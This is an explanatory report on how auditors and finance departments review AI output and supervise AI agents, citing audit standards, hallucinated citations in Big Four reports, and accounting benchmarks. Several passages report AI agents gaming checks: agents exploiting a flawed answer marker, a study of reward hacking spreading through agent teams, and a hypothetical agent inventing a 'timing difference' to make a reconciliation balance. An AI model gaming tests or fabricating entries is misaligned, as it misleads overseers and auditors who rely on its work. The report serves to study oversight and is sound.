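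ISA 220 (Revised) treats a tool as a resource, not a team member, so the person who used it has to answer to a supervisor for the output. Its guidance tells reviewers to consider whether the work supports the conclusions and whether the evidence is sufficient, and it names automation bias as a threat to professional scepticism. The American standard, AS 1201, similarly has supervisors evaluate whether the team performed and documented the work, achieved the aims of its procedures and obtained results that support its conclusions.

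When AI helps prepare a working paper, the user should review the output, and a more senior colleague should review the user's work. The second review can easily become a formality, because a tidy paper looks the same whether or not the user read the source documents. If the paper summarizes meeting minutes, for example, the senior colleague could check by reading the minutes of one meeting and asking the user what the summary left out.

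Participants in the IAASB's international roundtables regarded human oversight as non-negotiable, but the IAASB (2026) lists the direction, supervision and review of work done with AI tools among the practical challenges. The IAASB plans to publish a guide to using and overseeing these tools on individual audits in April or May 2027, according to its *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*. The guide will not add requirements.

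The standards on evidence apply to a tool's inputs as well as its output. ISA 500 requires auditors to consider whether information is relevant and reliable and, if the company produced it, to obtain evidence of its accuracy and completeness as necessary. For board minutes, the auditor would check that they have the final version from every meeting. A tool given only eleven of twelve sets of minutes can still produce a fluent summary in which every citation is correct, so checking the citations may not reveal the omission.

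The American standard on evidence, AS 1105, contains similar duties. The PCAOB amended it and related standards in 2024 to cover technology-assisted analysis, in which auditors use software to analyse electronic information. The changes apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. When a company passes on electronic information from outsiders, such as bank statements, auditors must now understand where it came from and how the company handled it. They must also test either the information for changes or the company's controls over it. An AI tool may read every file correctly without revealing that someone at the company edited one of them.

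Under another amendment, an auditor who uses a procedure for more than one purpose must design and perform it to achieve each one. A summary that helps an auditor decide where to look for risk is therefore not automatically good evidence that the company faces no lawsuits.

In August 2026, the IAASB proposed revising ISA 500 and two related standards. The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's auditing standards board, summarises the changes. Auditors would have to evaluate, not just consider, the relevance and reliability of information. The five proposed attributes of reliability are accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Auditors would focus on those that matter for the procedure and obtain evidence of reliability by testing controls or by other means.

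Under the proposals, information becomes audit evidence only after an auditor has applied audit procedures to it. An AI summary that someone files without checking would be unlikely to qualify. But auditors may use technological tools to perform procedures, so the wording doesn't require a person to reread everything a tool has processed. A new appendix gives guidance on such tools. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that principles will last longer than rules about particular technologies.

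Another proposal could make omissions more harmful. Auditors must currently do some direct testing of every material type of transaction and balance, however low they judge the risk. This testing may reveal a problem even if an AI summary left it out of the risk assessment. The IAASB would remove the requirement and rely more on the risk assessment. To balance this, it would require a stricter final evaluation of the evidence and more documentation. But if an AI summary left out a problem, the auditor might do no direct testing in that area at all. The consultation closes on 15 December 2026, and the IAASB expects to allow at least 18 months between approving the standards and bringing them into effect.

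### The Deloitte Australia report

The best-known failure to check AI output at an accounting firm involved a consulting report, which these standards don't cover. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review its system for penalising jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte did the work between December 2024 and June 2025, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), and the department published the report in July.

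Deloitte's report cited academic papers that don't exist and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, Fortune (2025) reported. Any checks by Deloitte before delivery and by the department before publication had failed to remove these errors. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed them and alerted the media. A journalist then asked the department about a welfare academic's concerns, and Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary, asked Deloitte to respond by the end of the day.

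The department published a corrected version on 3 October 2025, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model. The department said the recommendations had not changed. On 14 October, Deloitte (2025) apologised in a letter to the head of the department. It refunded just over A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The department had to correct the report again in February 2026.

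A reviewer could have found these errors just by looking up each reference and opening the judgment. Rudge also knew the field, which makes an unfamiliar paper or an odd quotation stand out. If the model had instead left out an important court case, an outside reader could not have found the omission by checking the footnotes.

### Later cases

The other three Big Four firms (EY, KPMG and PwC) have since had similar embarrassments, and Deloitte has had a second. In November 2025, a Canadian news outlet found at least four non-existent citations in a C$1.6 million health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for Newfoundland and Labrador, according to Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services*.

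GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-generated text, exposed the next three cases. In May 2026, EY Canada withdrew a study of loyalty programmes after GPTZero reported that 16 of the study's 27 citations were to sources that did not exist. EY told The Indian Express that the study was not connected to any client project (*EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations*).

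KPMG withdrew a report on the benefits of AI, as Moon (2026) reported in June in *A report on the benefits of AI*. GPTZero found that only 5 of the report's 45 citations pointed to genuine sources as written, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження*. Another 28 named real organisations or articles but had altered titles and invented details, so a reviewer who only skimmed the references could easily accept them. GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, but the Swiss bank UBS and the Swiss railway SBB both denied what KPMG had written about their use of AI.

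Constantin (2026) reported on a July case in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*. One of PwC's Middle East reports attributed a figure to an internal survey of chief executives, but the article cited in the footnote did not mention such a survey, according to Kundu in *PwC just got caught trying to pass AI slop as authentic research*. PwC said it was updating a limited number of citations. In *False info, real problems*, Gaetano (2026) judged that even the largest accounting firms had not brought hallucinations under control by September.

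All of these were consulting or marketing publications. As of early December 2026, there is no public case of reviewers missing fabricated AI output in an audit. This is only weak evidence that audit reviews work better, because the FRC has seen limited use of generative AI on audits so far and outsiders cannot check the work as Rudge and GPTZero did. Working papers are confidential, and shareholders see only the auditor's report. If a tool invented a contract term in a working paper, a colleague, an engagement quality reviewer or an inspector would have to find it.

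## Supervising AI agents while they work

A reviewer can check a summary of board minutes against the minutes, but an agent's working paper is harder to check because the agent may have taken dozens of steps to produce it and chosen many of them itself. The FRC therefore treats overseeing an agent while it runs separately from reviewing its final output.

### How an agent carries out an audit task

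Audit agents already search for unrecorded liabilities, which are bills that a company owed at year end but left out of its accounts. KPMG (2025) announced agents for this search in April 2025, along with others that trace expenses to supporting documents. Auditors usually start this search from payments made after year end. A company that pays in January for goods it received in December owed the money on 31 December, so the debt belongs in that year's accounts.

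In the kind of agent the FRC describes, a language model called the orchestrator plans and coordinates the work. It interprets the auditor's instruction as a goal and draws up a work programme to list the payments, choose which to test, find the invoice and delivery note for each, and check whether the ledger includes the debt. Software called a workflow engine then runs the steps, using a database for the payments, a text-recognition tool for scanned invoices and a calculator for the totals. The orchestrator combines the results and either finishes or starts another round, for example to look for a missing delivery note. If the task is always the same, a firm can write the work programme itself, which makes the agent less flexible but more predictable.

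The orchestrator may leave out part of the goal, plan tests that can't achieve it, or attribute to a tool a conclusion that the tool never produced. The goal can also drift during a long task. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the system compresses earlier material to make room, and each compression may slightly alter the original instruction. The FRC suggests keeping a separate record of the goal and the main interim results. The record helps keep the agent working toward the goal, and a supervisor can compare it with what the auditor asked for.

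### How an early error spreads

In a hypothetical audit, an agent searching for unrecorded liabilities plans to test only January payments because the company pays most suppliers within 30 days. One subsidiary pays after 60 days, so it doesn't pay for its December deliveries until February. The agent tests 140 January payments and reads every invoice correctly. It finds three unrecorded bills worth £45,000 in total and concludes that the amount is far below the £1 million threshold for a material misstatement.

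The resulting paper is coherent, its citations are correct and its figures add up. A manager who repeats ten of the 140 tests will get the same answers. But the subsidiary may have left out bills worth £2 million, and the manager will find them only by asking why the search stopped at the end of January.

The FRC warns that small errors can grow as components pass work along, which it calls amplification. It also warns of information distortion, which can happen even when every component works properly. For example, a bank's letter might say that it expects to extend a loan if its credit committee approves. One step simplifies this to "the bank expects to extend the loan", dropping the condition, and the next simplifies it further by listing the loan among the company's available funding.

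The more steps an agent takes, the more likely it is to make an error. If it takes 20 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, and nothing corrects its mistakes, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. To reduce that to 1%, each step would have to be right about 99.95% of the time. The calculation is crude, since many errors are harmless and later steps expose some of them, as when two totals don't agree. But it supports the FRC's advice to remove unnecessary steps and to review work early, before the agent builds more on a mistake.

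### Where to put the control points

A firm can place a control point at a fixed stage of the work. In the search for liabilities, the best stage is probably after the agent has made its plan and before it tests any payments. A supervisor who knows the company can then point out, for example, that one subsidiary pays late, and correcting the plan takes almost no work. This check won't catch an invoice that the agent misreads later, or help if the supervisor doesn't know that the subsidiary pays late.

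Another kind of control point makes the agent wait for approval before it takes any action on a set list, such as emailing a customer or changing the audit file. Ordinary software can enforce this rule, so it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The rule works well for actions that are hard to undo, but it doesn't catch poor reasoning unless that reasoning leads to a listed action. A firm could catch the January cut-off by adding "exclude items from testing" to the list.

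A firm can also check an agent after a set time or amount of work, which may reveal that its goal has drifted, that it is repeating itself, or that its results have suddenly changed. The interval has to suit the agents' speed. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, described an experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical problems at 11:18. At 12:15, when the agents had solved 37, one discovered a flaw in the program that marked their answers. The exploit spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. A supervisor making hourly checks would have checked at 12:18, three minutes after the discovery, and again at 13:18, long after the last false solution.

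Adding control points does not always improve oversight. The FRC warns that a person's decision at a control point can itself cause a deficient output if the person doesn't understand the task, lacks technical knowledge or shows automation bias. A supervisor who must approve 200 routine actions a day may give a bad plan no more attention than those actions. The FRC leaves the choice of control points to the firm's judgement and suggests testing individual components to find the weak ones.

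### When the agent asks for help

A firm can also let the agent decide when to involve a person, as in the FRC's contract-review example. This saves time, but it depends on how well the model detects its own uncertainty.

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 90% confidence to each of 100 answers, about 90 of them will be correct. In a hypothetical audit, an agent matches 1,000 invoices to deliveries and refers any match with a confidence below 90% to an auditor. It refers 100 and reports an average confidence of 97% for the other 900. If the agent is well calibrated, about 27 of those 900 matches are wrong. If it is overconfident and only 90% are right, 90 are wrong. The auditor receives the same 100 referrals in both cases, so can't tell from them whether the agent is overconfident. Checking a random 100 of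 the other 900 matches would help, since the auditor should find about three errors if the agent is well calibrated and about ten if it is overconfident.

Little public evidence shows which of these cases is closer to the truth for audit agents. The FRC gives no figures on overconfidence, and neither do EY's and Deloitte's 2026 launch announcements for their agents. Good results on general-knowledge questions wouldn't be enough to tell, because an agent could be well calibrated on typed invoices and overconfident on scanned contracts.

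Even perfect calibration would not have revealed the January cut-off, because the agent can give a confidence level for each payment it tested but not for the February payments it never looked at.

A model may also come across a plain problem and fail to report it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a Harvard Business School experiment that gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Among agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also shown an accepted cheat, reported the faulty test in all 84 of its trials. An instruction to stop and explain can work very well with one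 model and badly with another, so a firm needs to test it on the model it plans to use.

### Project Exponential

KPMG's UK firm tried agents on a whole audit in 2026, in an experiment called Project Exponential. The Irish Times reported that more than 100 agents examined the financial statements of an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, the index of companies just below the 100 largest on the London Stock Exchange. KPMG's accountants carried out a conventional audit at the same time, and the firm relied only on their work when it signed off the accounts.

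A team built the agents in four months. The agents gathered and analysed data, documented the work and formed draft conclusions. They worked with one another autonomously and could suggest next steps. Staff set the agents' objectives, supplied information about the business and earlier audits, checked the work periodically and challenged the conclusions. An audit partner then signed off the experimental audit as if it were a real one.

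Cath Burnet, KPMG's UK head of audit, said that the agents went much deeper than the regular team in several cases and sometimes asked "better questions". In one area, a person had to intervene because an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. It is unclear from the published account whether the agent asked for help or someone noticed the failure. This matters because a failure that an agent reports is much less dangerous than one that a supervisor happens to find.

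KPMG said that two partners and a director had worked on the project with senior managers and junior staff, but declined to give the exact size of the team. The FRC received a high-level overview. KPMG saw clear opportunities to save time but would not say whether fees would fall. It had not responded to a request for more details when ITPro published *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*. The Irish Times' report does not give the number of errors the agents made, the hours spent on either audit or any examples of the better questions.

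KPMG plans to extend the project to as many as 20 larger audits and hopes eventually to offer AI-based audits to clients. Burnet said that the technology was not yet available at the scale needed for thousands of audits, that some companies may not want it, and that few have clean enough data.

### What a parallel audit can show

A parallel audit is a good way to find where the AI agents' findings differ from the accountants'. If the agents flag a contract that the accountants passed over, or the reverse, the firm can investigate and decide which was right. It can do this on a real company's untidy records without putting the audit opinion at risk.

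Comparing the two audits is much less informative about errors that both miss, because nobody has a list of everything wrong with the accounts. The accounts may also contain no serious errors. At the rate of restatements in the FRC's 2025/26 review (14 in 248), 20 trial audits would include about one company that had to restate its accounts, so agents that were poor at finding misstatements could still complete the trials without an obvious failure. KPMG could test the agents more directly by planting errors in a copy of a company's records and counting how many they find.

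Twenty audits is also a small sample. Even if all of them went well, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious failure would be about 14%, by the same calculation used for a tool's test cases. Each audit contains thousands of smaller decisions, and counting errors in those would give the firm far more evidence. However, these decisions are not independent, because one bad plan can cause errors in hundreds of them.

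An ordinary engagement team with a filing deadline may supervise the agents in Project Exponential less well than the people who ran the trial. Those people knew the trial was meant to find faults, and some of them had built the agents.

### How far other firms have gone

PwC has run several parallel audits to test AI extensively without relying on it, its global assurance leader, Andy Hammond, told the Financial Times. Accounting Times reported that the firm in Australia described a platform on which AI handles workflows, initial analyses and data-driven tasks, while auditors remain in charge of context, communication and final judgements.

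Other firms are putting agents into live audits. EY (2026) announced in April that it was building a multi-agent system into the platform that 130,000 staff use on 160,000 audits. It expects the system to support every audit activity from start to finish by 2028. In June, Deloitte (2026) launched a network of agents for nearly 85,000 audit and assurance staff. The agents extract data, analyse evidence, draft documentation and develop preliminary conclusions for people to review.

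These are the firms' own announcements, and making an agent available to 130,000 people doesn't mean all of them use it. Will Bible, who leads Deloitte's digital audit products in the United States, said in CFO Brew's *How AI is reshaping the audit* in April 2026 that people still had to review AI output, and that he didn't think the tools could evaluate anomalies yet. In June 2026, Deloitte's new agents were drafting conclusions.

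### Grant Thornton's objection

Grant Thornton's UK firm has challenged the idea that a person can take over at the end of such a process. David Gartside, its head of digital technology, compared the danger to the complacency of drivers in partly self-driving cars, according to the Greek business site ot.gr, which reported on the firm's comments to the Financial Times. A person who checks the result after a machine has done almost all the work may be unable to detect a fundamental error made at the start. Wendy Russell, the firm's head of audit, warned that competing to offer the fastest and cheapest automated audit could become a race to the bottom.

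The January cut-off is this kind of error. By the last stage, the manager has 140 correct tests and a sensible conclusion, and very little that points back to the plan. The junior who used to do this work by hand might have heard from the subsidiary's bookkeeper that the subsidiary pays late, but an auditor who joins at the end has not had that conversation.

Grant Thornton has a commercial interest here, since it competes with larger firms that can spend far more on agents. The firm itself says that 83% of its staff use generative AI every week, and it is testing a method in which auditors form their own judgement before they see the AI's.

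The larger firms have not answered Gartside directly, but they describe systems in which people are involved well before the last stage. PwC's *Experience beyond numbers* describes safeguards at every step, with professionals directing, supervising and reviewing the work. KPMG's staff checked the agents periodically, and Burnet said that the system gave "full visibility and full traceability", with a record of the agents' interactions with documents down to individual characters.

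This is a good reply if the early checks cover the goal and the plan. Someone who checks each stage only against the one before it could approve the whole liabilities search, because every later stage follows correctly from the plan. Traceability helps once somebody suspects a problem, but a reviewer reading a detailed record of 140 correct tests would have no reason to suspect one.

### Using one model to check another

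AI agents produce so much output that firms have a reason to let a second model do some of the checking. The FRC argues that models differ in their capabilities and biases, so one may catch what another missed, and that even the same model can give a meaningful review with a different prompt.

A second model that checks an agent's work is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent leaves 10 serious errors in 100 papers, and the checking model found 80% of errors in earlier tests. If the two models' failures are unrelated, two errors will remain. But the agent's errors may cluster in the hardest material, such as faint scans and ambiguous clauses, and the checker may struggle with the same material. If it finds only 40% of these errors, six will remain. A firm should measure the checker on mistakes its agents have made, not on errors that testers invented. Choosing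 a model from a different vendor may reduce the overlap, but models from different vendors are still trained on much of the same text. A different vendor also doesn't help if both models receive only January's payments, because both will miss any error that appears only in February's.

Vaid found that a model can be very good at checking agents that run the same model. In one experiment, gpt-5.6-luna reviewed code from such agents and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. These cheats broke an explicit rule in code the reviewer could read, which makes them easier to detect than a missing document.

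Cheating spread even when the reviewer caught it. Each cheat was then seen by another agent in the team's shared record, nearly always labelled as rejected by the reviewer. Of the 172 agents that saw one, 59 (34%) still cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone in an earlier experiment. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The study comprised 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

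Agents working on an audit could face similar temptations. For example, a group of agents might have to reconcile ledgers with bank statements, with an automatic check that accepts any reconciliation that balances. One agent could make the figures balance by adding a made-up "timing difference". Other agents could then see in the shared file that the entry was accepted, and do the same for other accounts. Vaid's experiments don't show how likely this is. All of them used programming problems with a faulty test, most used a single model, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, so the choice of model may matter more than any other precaution.

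The study suggests some precautions for firms whose agents share their work. When an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, the number of cheats fell from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. Warnings were far less effective once the system had accepted a cheat, with 82% of agents still cheating after a warning. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. Starting each task with a new agent may also help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on their next problem, but the effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes.

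### Whether reviewers have enough time

People are still needed, but agents can produce work much faster than people can read it. Anthropic has pointed out that existing institutions assume that oversight at human speed is enough. Bible expects the volume of material to increase for everyone because AI lets auditors examine more data.

In a hypothetical audit, agents produce 400 working papers, of which 20 contain a serious error. A full review takes 45 minutes per paper and has an 80% chance of finding an error. A quick review takes 15 minutes and has a 30% chance. The audit team has 120 hours for all its checking. It could spend 20 of those hours checking the agents' plans before they start work. Twelve of the 20 errors begin in the plans, and this check would prevent nine of them.

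| How the team spends its time | Hours | Serious errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of all 400 papers | 300 | 4 |
| Quick review of all 400 papers | 100 | 14 |
| Full review of 160 papers chosen at random | 120 | 14 |
| Check of the plans, then quick review of all 400 papers | 120 | 8 |

The best option exceeds the team's budget. Of the others, checking the plans helps most, because 20 hours of checking prevents nine errors, while 100 hours of quick review finds only about three. The advantage depends on how many errors begin in the plans. If none did, 14 errors would remain, about the same as without the early check.

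The shortage of time is partly the firm's own choice. If a junior would have needed 7.5 hours to prepare each paper, the agents have saved 3,000 hours. Reviewing every paper fully would take the team another 180 hours, or 6% of the saving, though it would need people with enough experience, and the firm also has to pay for the agents. In CFO Brew's *A look at PwC's next generation audit* (2025), PwC stressed the need for human oversight when asked whether AI tools would reduce the minimum number of staff on an audit. By April 2026, PwC had reduced its entry-level hiring by a couple of percentage points.

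Clients may want the saving passed on to them. In 2025, KPMG International, which coordinates KPMG's national firms, told its auditor, Grant Thornton, that AI should make the audit cheaper and threatened to switch auditors, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026). It also argued that its books were fairly simple. The fee fell by 14%, from $416,000 to $357,000. A firm might absorb a cut of that size without reducing its checks, but one that passes the whole saving on to its clients will not have the extra 180 hours.

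## Human checks inside company finance departments

Auditors start from accounts that the company's own staff have prepared and checked. Those staff increasingly use AI too, and they have the first chance to find its errors. They also know things an outsider may not, such as which supplier changed its billing in June.

### Where AI enters the accounts

Most ledger entries begin with coding, or assigning a transaction to an account such as rent, wages or equipment. An AI tool can read an invoice and propose the account. At month end, the finance department reconciles the ledger with outside records and adds accruals, which are entries for costs the company has incurred but not yet been billed for. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes agents that calculate accruals, prepare journal entries and match invoices between companies in the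 same group.

AI also contributes to estimates. KPMG's *AI and automation in financial reporting* (2024) gives cash flow predictions, stock valuations and allowances for bad loans as examples. KPMG's *AI's transformative role in financial reporting* (2025) says that Alphabet uses AI tools to analyse contracts and draft accounting memos on subjects such as revenue. A language model can then turn such memos into draft disclosures for the notes to the accounts. An error in a memo can do more damage than a miscoded invoice, because one memo may determine how the company records revenue from hundreds of contracts.

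The SEC's accounting staff believes companies still use AI mainly for accounting research and document review. Some companies have begun using it to close the books, combine the accounts of group companies and run internal controls, according to Sabah's *SEC'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026), a Turkish press report on a new staff statement.

### When a review is an internal control

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the management of a US-listed company must assess each year whether its internal control over financial reporting is effective. At larger companies, the auditor must also give an opinion on whether it is effective. If a company relies on its financial controller to catch errors in a ledger where AI assigns entries to accounts, the controller's review is part of that internal control. Management then needs evidence that the review takes place and that it would catch a material error.

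Most US companies base this assessment on a framework from COSO, a joint initiative of five accounting and finance associations. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* applied the framework to generative AI in February 2026. It sets stricter expectations for cases where management relies on AI, meaning that an AI system's output is part of the evidence that a control works.

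In COSO's example of reliance, a tool matches journal entries to supporting documents, and management approves the postings using only the tool's output. The managers have no independent evidence that the matches are right, so the company should keep a record of the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose samples, and show how it resolved exceptions.

COSO expects less evidence if someone redoes all the matches, or a sample of them, and documents the result. But a sample can be a weak basis for accepting less evidence. If a controller redoes 20 of 5,000 matches and finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the tool's error rate is still about 14%, and the company is effectively relying on the tool for the other 4,980 matches.

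### What makes a review precise enough

In a management review control, a manager examines figures or estimates to catch errors large enough to matter. For example, a controller might compare each month's costs with the budget and investigate large differences. The control's precision is the size of the smallest error it would reliably catch.

Precision depends partly on the threshold for follow-up. A controller who investigates differences above £25,000 will usually miss an error of £12,000. Precision also depends on the data. If the finance department based this year's budget on last year's ledger, and the tool was already miscoding invoices then, the budget contains the same error and no difference appears. The controller also needs to know that the report covers every site and agrees with the ledger.

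The reviewer needs enough knowledge to form an expectation before reading the figures. For example, a reviewer who knows that a factory replaced its boiler in May will question a report that shows normal spending there, while one who knows only the budget may be relieved that there is no overspend.

A signature on the report is poor evidence of a review, because it doesn't show what the reviewer questioned. A better record might say that repairs at one site were £31,000 under budget, that the site manager said a job had been postponed, and that the controller confirmed the postponement with the contractor's revised order. For forecasts and other AI-generated judgements, COSO also wants companies to record disagreements between reviewers.

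AI can weaken human review by supplying the explanation as well as the figure. Alphabet's planning teams use AI to analyse differences from budget and write up the causes. If one tool miscodes repair bills and another attributes the low repair costs to mild weather, a controller who accepts that explanation has relied on AI for both the figure and the reason for it. Calling the site manager would be a better check.

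### How small coding errors add up

Suppose a company has ten sites and a threshold of £1 million for a material misstatement. An AI tool codes the company's 96,000 supplier invoices a year and gets 99% of them right. The other 960 are repair bills, averaging £1,500 each, that the tool codes as equipment purchases.

A company deducts the cost of repairs from profit immediately but spreads the cost of equipment over the years it is used. The miscoding therefore overstates profit by £1.44 million, less about £70,000 of depreciation if the company spreads the cost over ten years. The remaining £1.37 million is a material misstatement.

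Each month, the controller compares repair costs at each site with the budget and follows up differences above £25,000. The errors average only £12,000 per site per month, and they make spending look low, which rarely prompts complaints. If a site's repair costs normally vary around the budget with a standard deviation of £5,000, the controller can expect less than one alert in the year.

| Monthly follow-up rule | Alerts a year without the errors | Alerts a year with the errors |
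|---|---|---|
| Difference above £25,000 at any site | 0 | Fewer than 1 |
| Difference above £8,000 at any site | 13 | 95 |
| Difference above £50,000 for all sites combined | 0 | 12 |

A lower threshold for each site would expose the problem but cause about 13 false alarms in a normal year. Checking the total across sites works better, because random differences between sites partly cancel out while errors in the same direction add up to £120,000 a month. The controller would probably get an alert in the first month, assuming the budget is sound and the sites' costs vary independently. A harsh winter, for example, could raise repair costs at every site and hide some of the error.

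The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. Ten bookkeepers might make different mistakes that partly offset one another, but one model can make the same mistake at every site. A site accountant who spots the mistake may correct only that site's invoices, though US-listed companies must have a procedure for taking accounting complaints to the audit committee.

Munter, then the SEC's chief accountant, warned in *The Importance Of A Comprehensive Risk Assessment By Auditors And Management* (2023) against judging problems one at a time and concluding that none is serious. The warning also applies to a controller who sees ten small differences and dismisses each one, although Munter wasn't writing about AI coding.

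### Controls besides human review

COSO lists five ways to control an AI system: human review, performance testing on known cases, comparison with another model, monitoring of outputs for anomalies, and validation by an outside party. Alphabet's controller, Amie Thuener, had described the same five in December 2025. Financial Executives International's *FEI Releases "AI Framework"* (2026) describes a framework, written by accounting leaders at large companies, that includes the first four. The framework focuses on whether outputs are right and does not try to audit a model's inner workings.

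These methods can be combined. In one COSO example, an agent posts a reconciliation automatically only if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and the item breaks no policy, and sends everything else to a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and the company then checks a sample of postings. Without the approval rule, a controller in a hurry to close the books could clear a long queue by lowering the threshold.

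COSO also describes a case in which a review caught an error. A tool that estimated accruals from past invoices failed to record a supplier's monthly cost after the supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing. Staff noticed the gap when they analysed differences at month end, where one missing accrual is easier to see than 960 small coding errors. The close took longer, and the omission contributed to an adjustment the following month. The company then added alerts for changes in billing patterns and had the controller review the accrual logic at each close.

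### What SEC staff have said

The SEC has no special rules for AI in financial reporting. At a conference in December 2025, its staff said that established governance and risk management principles still applied. Senior associate chief accountant Nigel James wanted boards and committees to have the expertise to assess AI risks, according to KPMG. His colleague Anita Doutt stressed explainability and audit trails, and said that companies need to monitor models continuously because models change. An account of the conference by the Center for Audit Quality, a US industry body, adds that auditors should understand and document a model's design, and that human oversight remains important in AI-driven controls (CAQ, 2025).

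In June 2026, deputy chief accountant Michal Dusza said that AI was changing too quickly for prescriptive guidance, according to *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* (Ho, 2026). He instead asked whether management knows which of its service providers use AI, what controls cover the data, and whether risk assessments keep up with employees who create their own AI tools.

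The staff's latest statement, which Sabah reported on 4 December 2026, takes the same approach. Existing laws and control frameworks still apply, and management cannot transfer its responsibility to a technology vendor. The staff want a human to be responsible for the numbers at all times.

It is less clear how much that person has to read. KPMG expects companies to move gradually from human review to automated controls as they gain confidence in AI. A named controller could be accountable for an automated check without looking at individual entries. That seems reasonable for low-value invoices if the check is tested regularly, but much less so for a memo that determines how the company records revenue.

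### How accountants work with AI

The most detailed field evidence comes from *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT. They surveyed 277 accountants, and a vendor of AI accounting software gave them data on hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and medium-sized companies. They ran the surveys in November 2024 and March 2025, and nearly all the respondents either used the vendor's software or worked for the vendor, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025). The results may not apply to large companies or to newer models.

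Accountants who used AI closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner, a reduction of roughly a third from the average close of about 21.6 days. Those who used AI extensively spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about three and a half hours in a 40-hour week. AI users also supported 55% more clients per week, but CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025) reports no significant difference in the number of unique clients overall, so they may have served the same clients more often.

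The evidence on quality is weaker. AI use was associated with a 12% increase in the number of different accounts in the ledger. More accounts can make a report more informative, for example by splitting payroll into wages, bonuses and benefits, but transactions can still be recorded in the wrong accounts. The companies had also chosen to use AI, so they may have been better run to begin with. To address this, Choi and Xie planned an experiment that would randomly assign access to AI among about 300 accountants. In a pilot, the accountants with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately.

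The software gives a confidence score with each suggestion. CFO Dive reported that experienced accountants stepped in more often when the score was low, while less experienced ones sometimes followed the AI anyway or made too little use of good suggestions. An increase of one standard deviation in experience was also associated with 6% more use of AI for categorising transactions and 3% less for accruals, which need more judgement.

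MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that accountants generally tended to follow the AI when it suggested diverging categories for uncertain transactions. Whatever the reason junior accountants defer to the tool, a company could send low-confidence items to its most experienced staff. But mistakes the AI made with high confidence would still get through, as they do when an agent decides for itself when to ask for help.

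### How well models keep the books

The number of errors reviewers have to catch depends on the task. AI may already be better at coding transactions than the people it replaces. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reports that five general-purpose models beat outsourced accountants in a 2026 test on 2,000 transactions from four businesses. The best model scored 81%, or 87% with extra tools and instructions. Digits sells accounting software and reports 97.8% for its own product, so it has an interest in the comparison. Still, if the accountants scored below 81%, human coding has too many errors to serve as a standard of accuracy.

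Another software company, DualEntry, tested 42 models on 101 tasks across eight areas of accounting. *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (Abaza, 2026) reported in August that the best model, Grok 4.5, scored 84.2%. In an April round with ten models, the top score was 79.2%, according to ERP News' *AI Still Falls Short of End-to-End Accounting, Despite Benchmark Gains*. Newer models did not always do better. In August, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.2% and the later Opus 5 scored 72.3%.

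Month-end work is much harder. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks set in ten fictional companies. Experts wrote the tasks and an average of about 14 marking criteria for each. A model had to find and read seven or eight files per task, for example to reconcile two records or calculate an accrual. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. It did worst on schedules and accruals, where it met 51.0%.

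The models were also inconsistent. Each attempted every task eight times. Muse Spark 1.1 got 21.5% of the tasks completely right at least once, but no model got more than 2.6% completely right all eight times. A controller who sees a tool complete one reconciliation perfectly therefore has little evidence that it will get next month's reconciliation right. These results date from July 2026, and newer models may do better.

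An entry with the right account and amount can still cite the wrong documents. This happened with 52% of such entries in part of *FinBalance* (2026), a test on synthetic accounting documents. Telling the model more firmly to cite its sources reduced this share by only 1.4 percentage points. A reviewer who checks only the account and the amount would approve these entries, and the problem might surface when an auditor asks for the invoice.

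These tests have advanced since AccountingBench, which the AI research team Penrose built in 2025 from a year of a real business's books. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* cited such studies as evidence that language models were unsuited to accurate accounting. That conclusion now looks too broad, at least for coding transactions.

### How the external auditor tests the review

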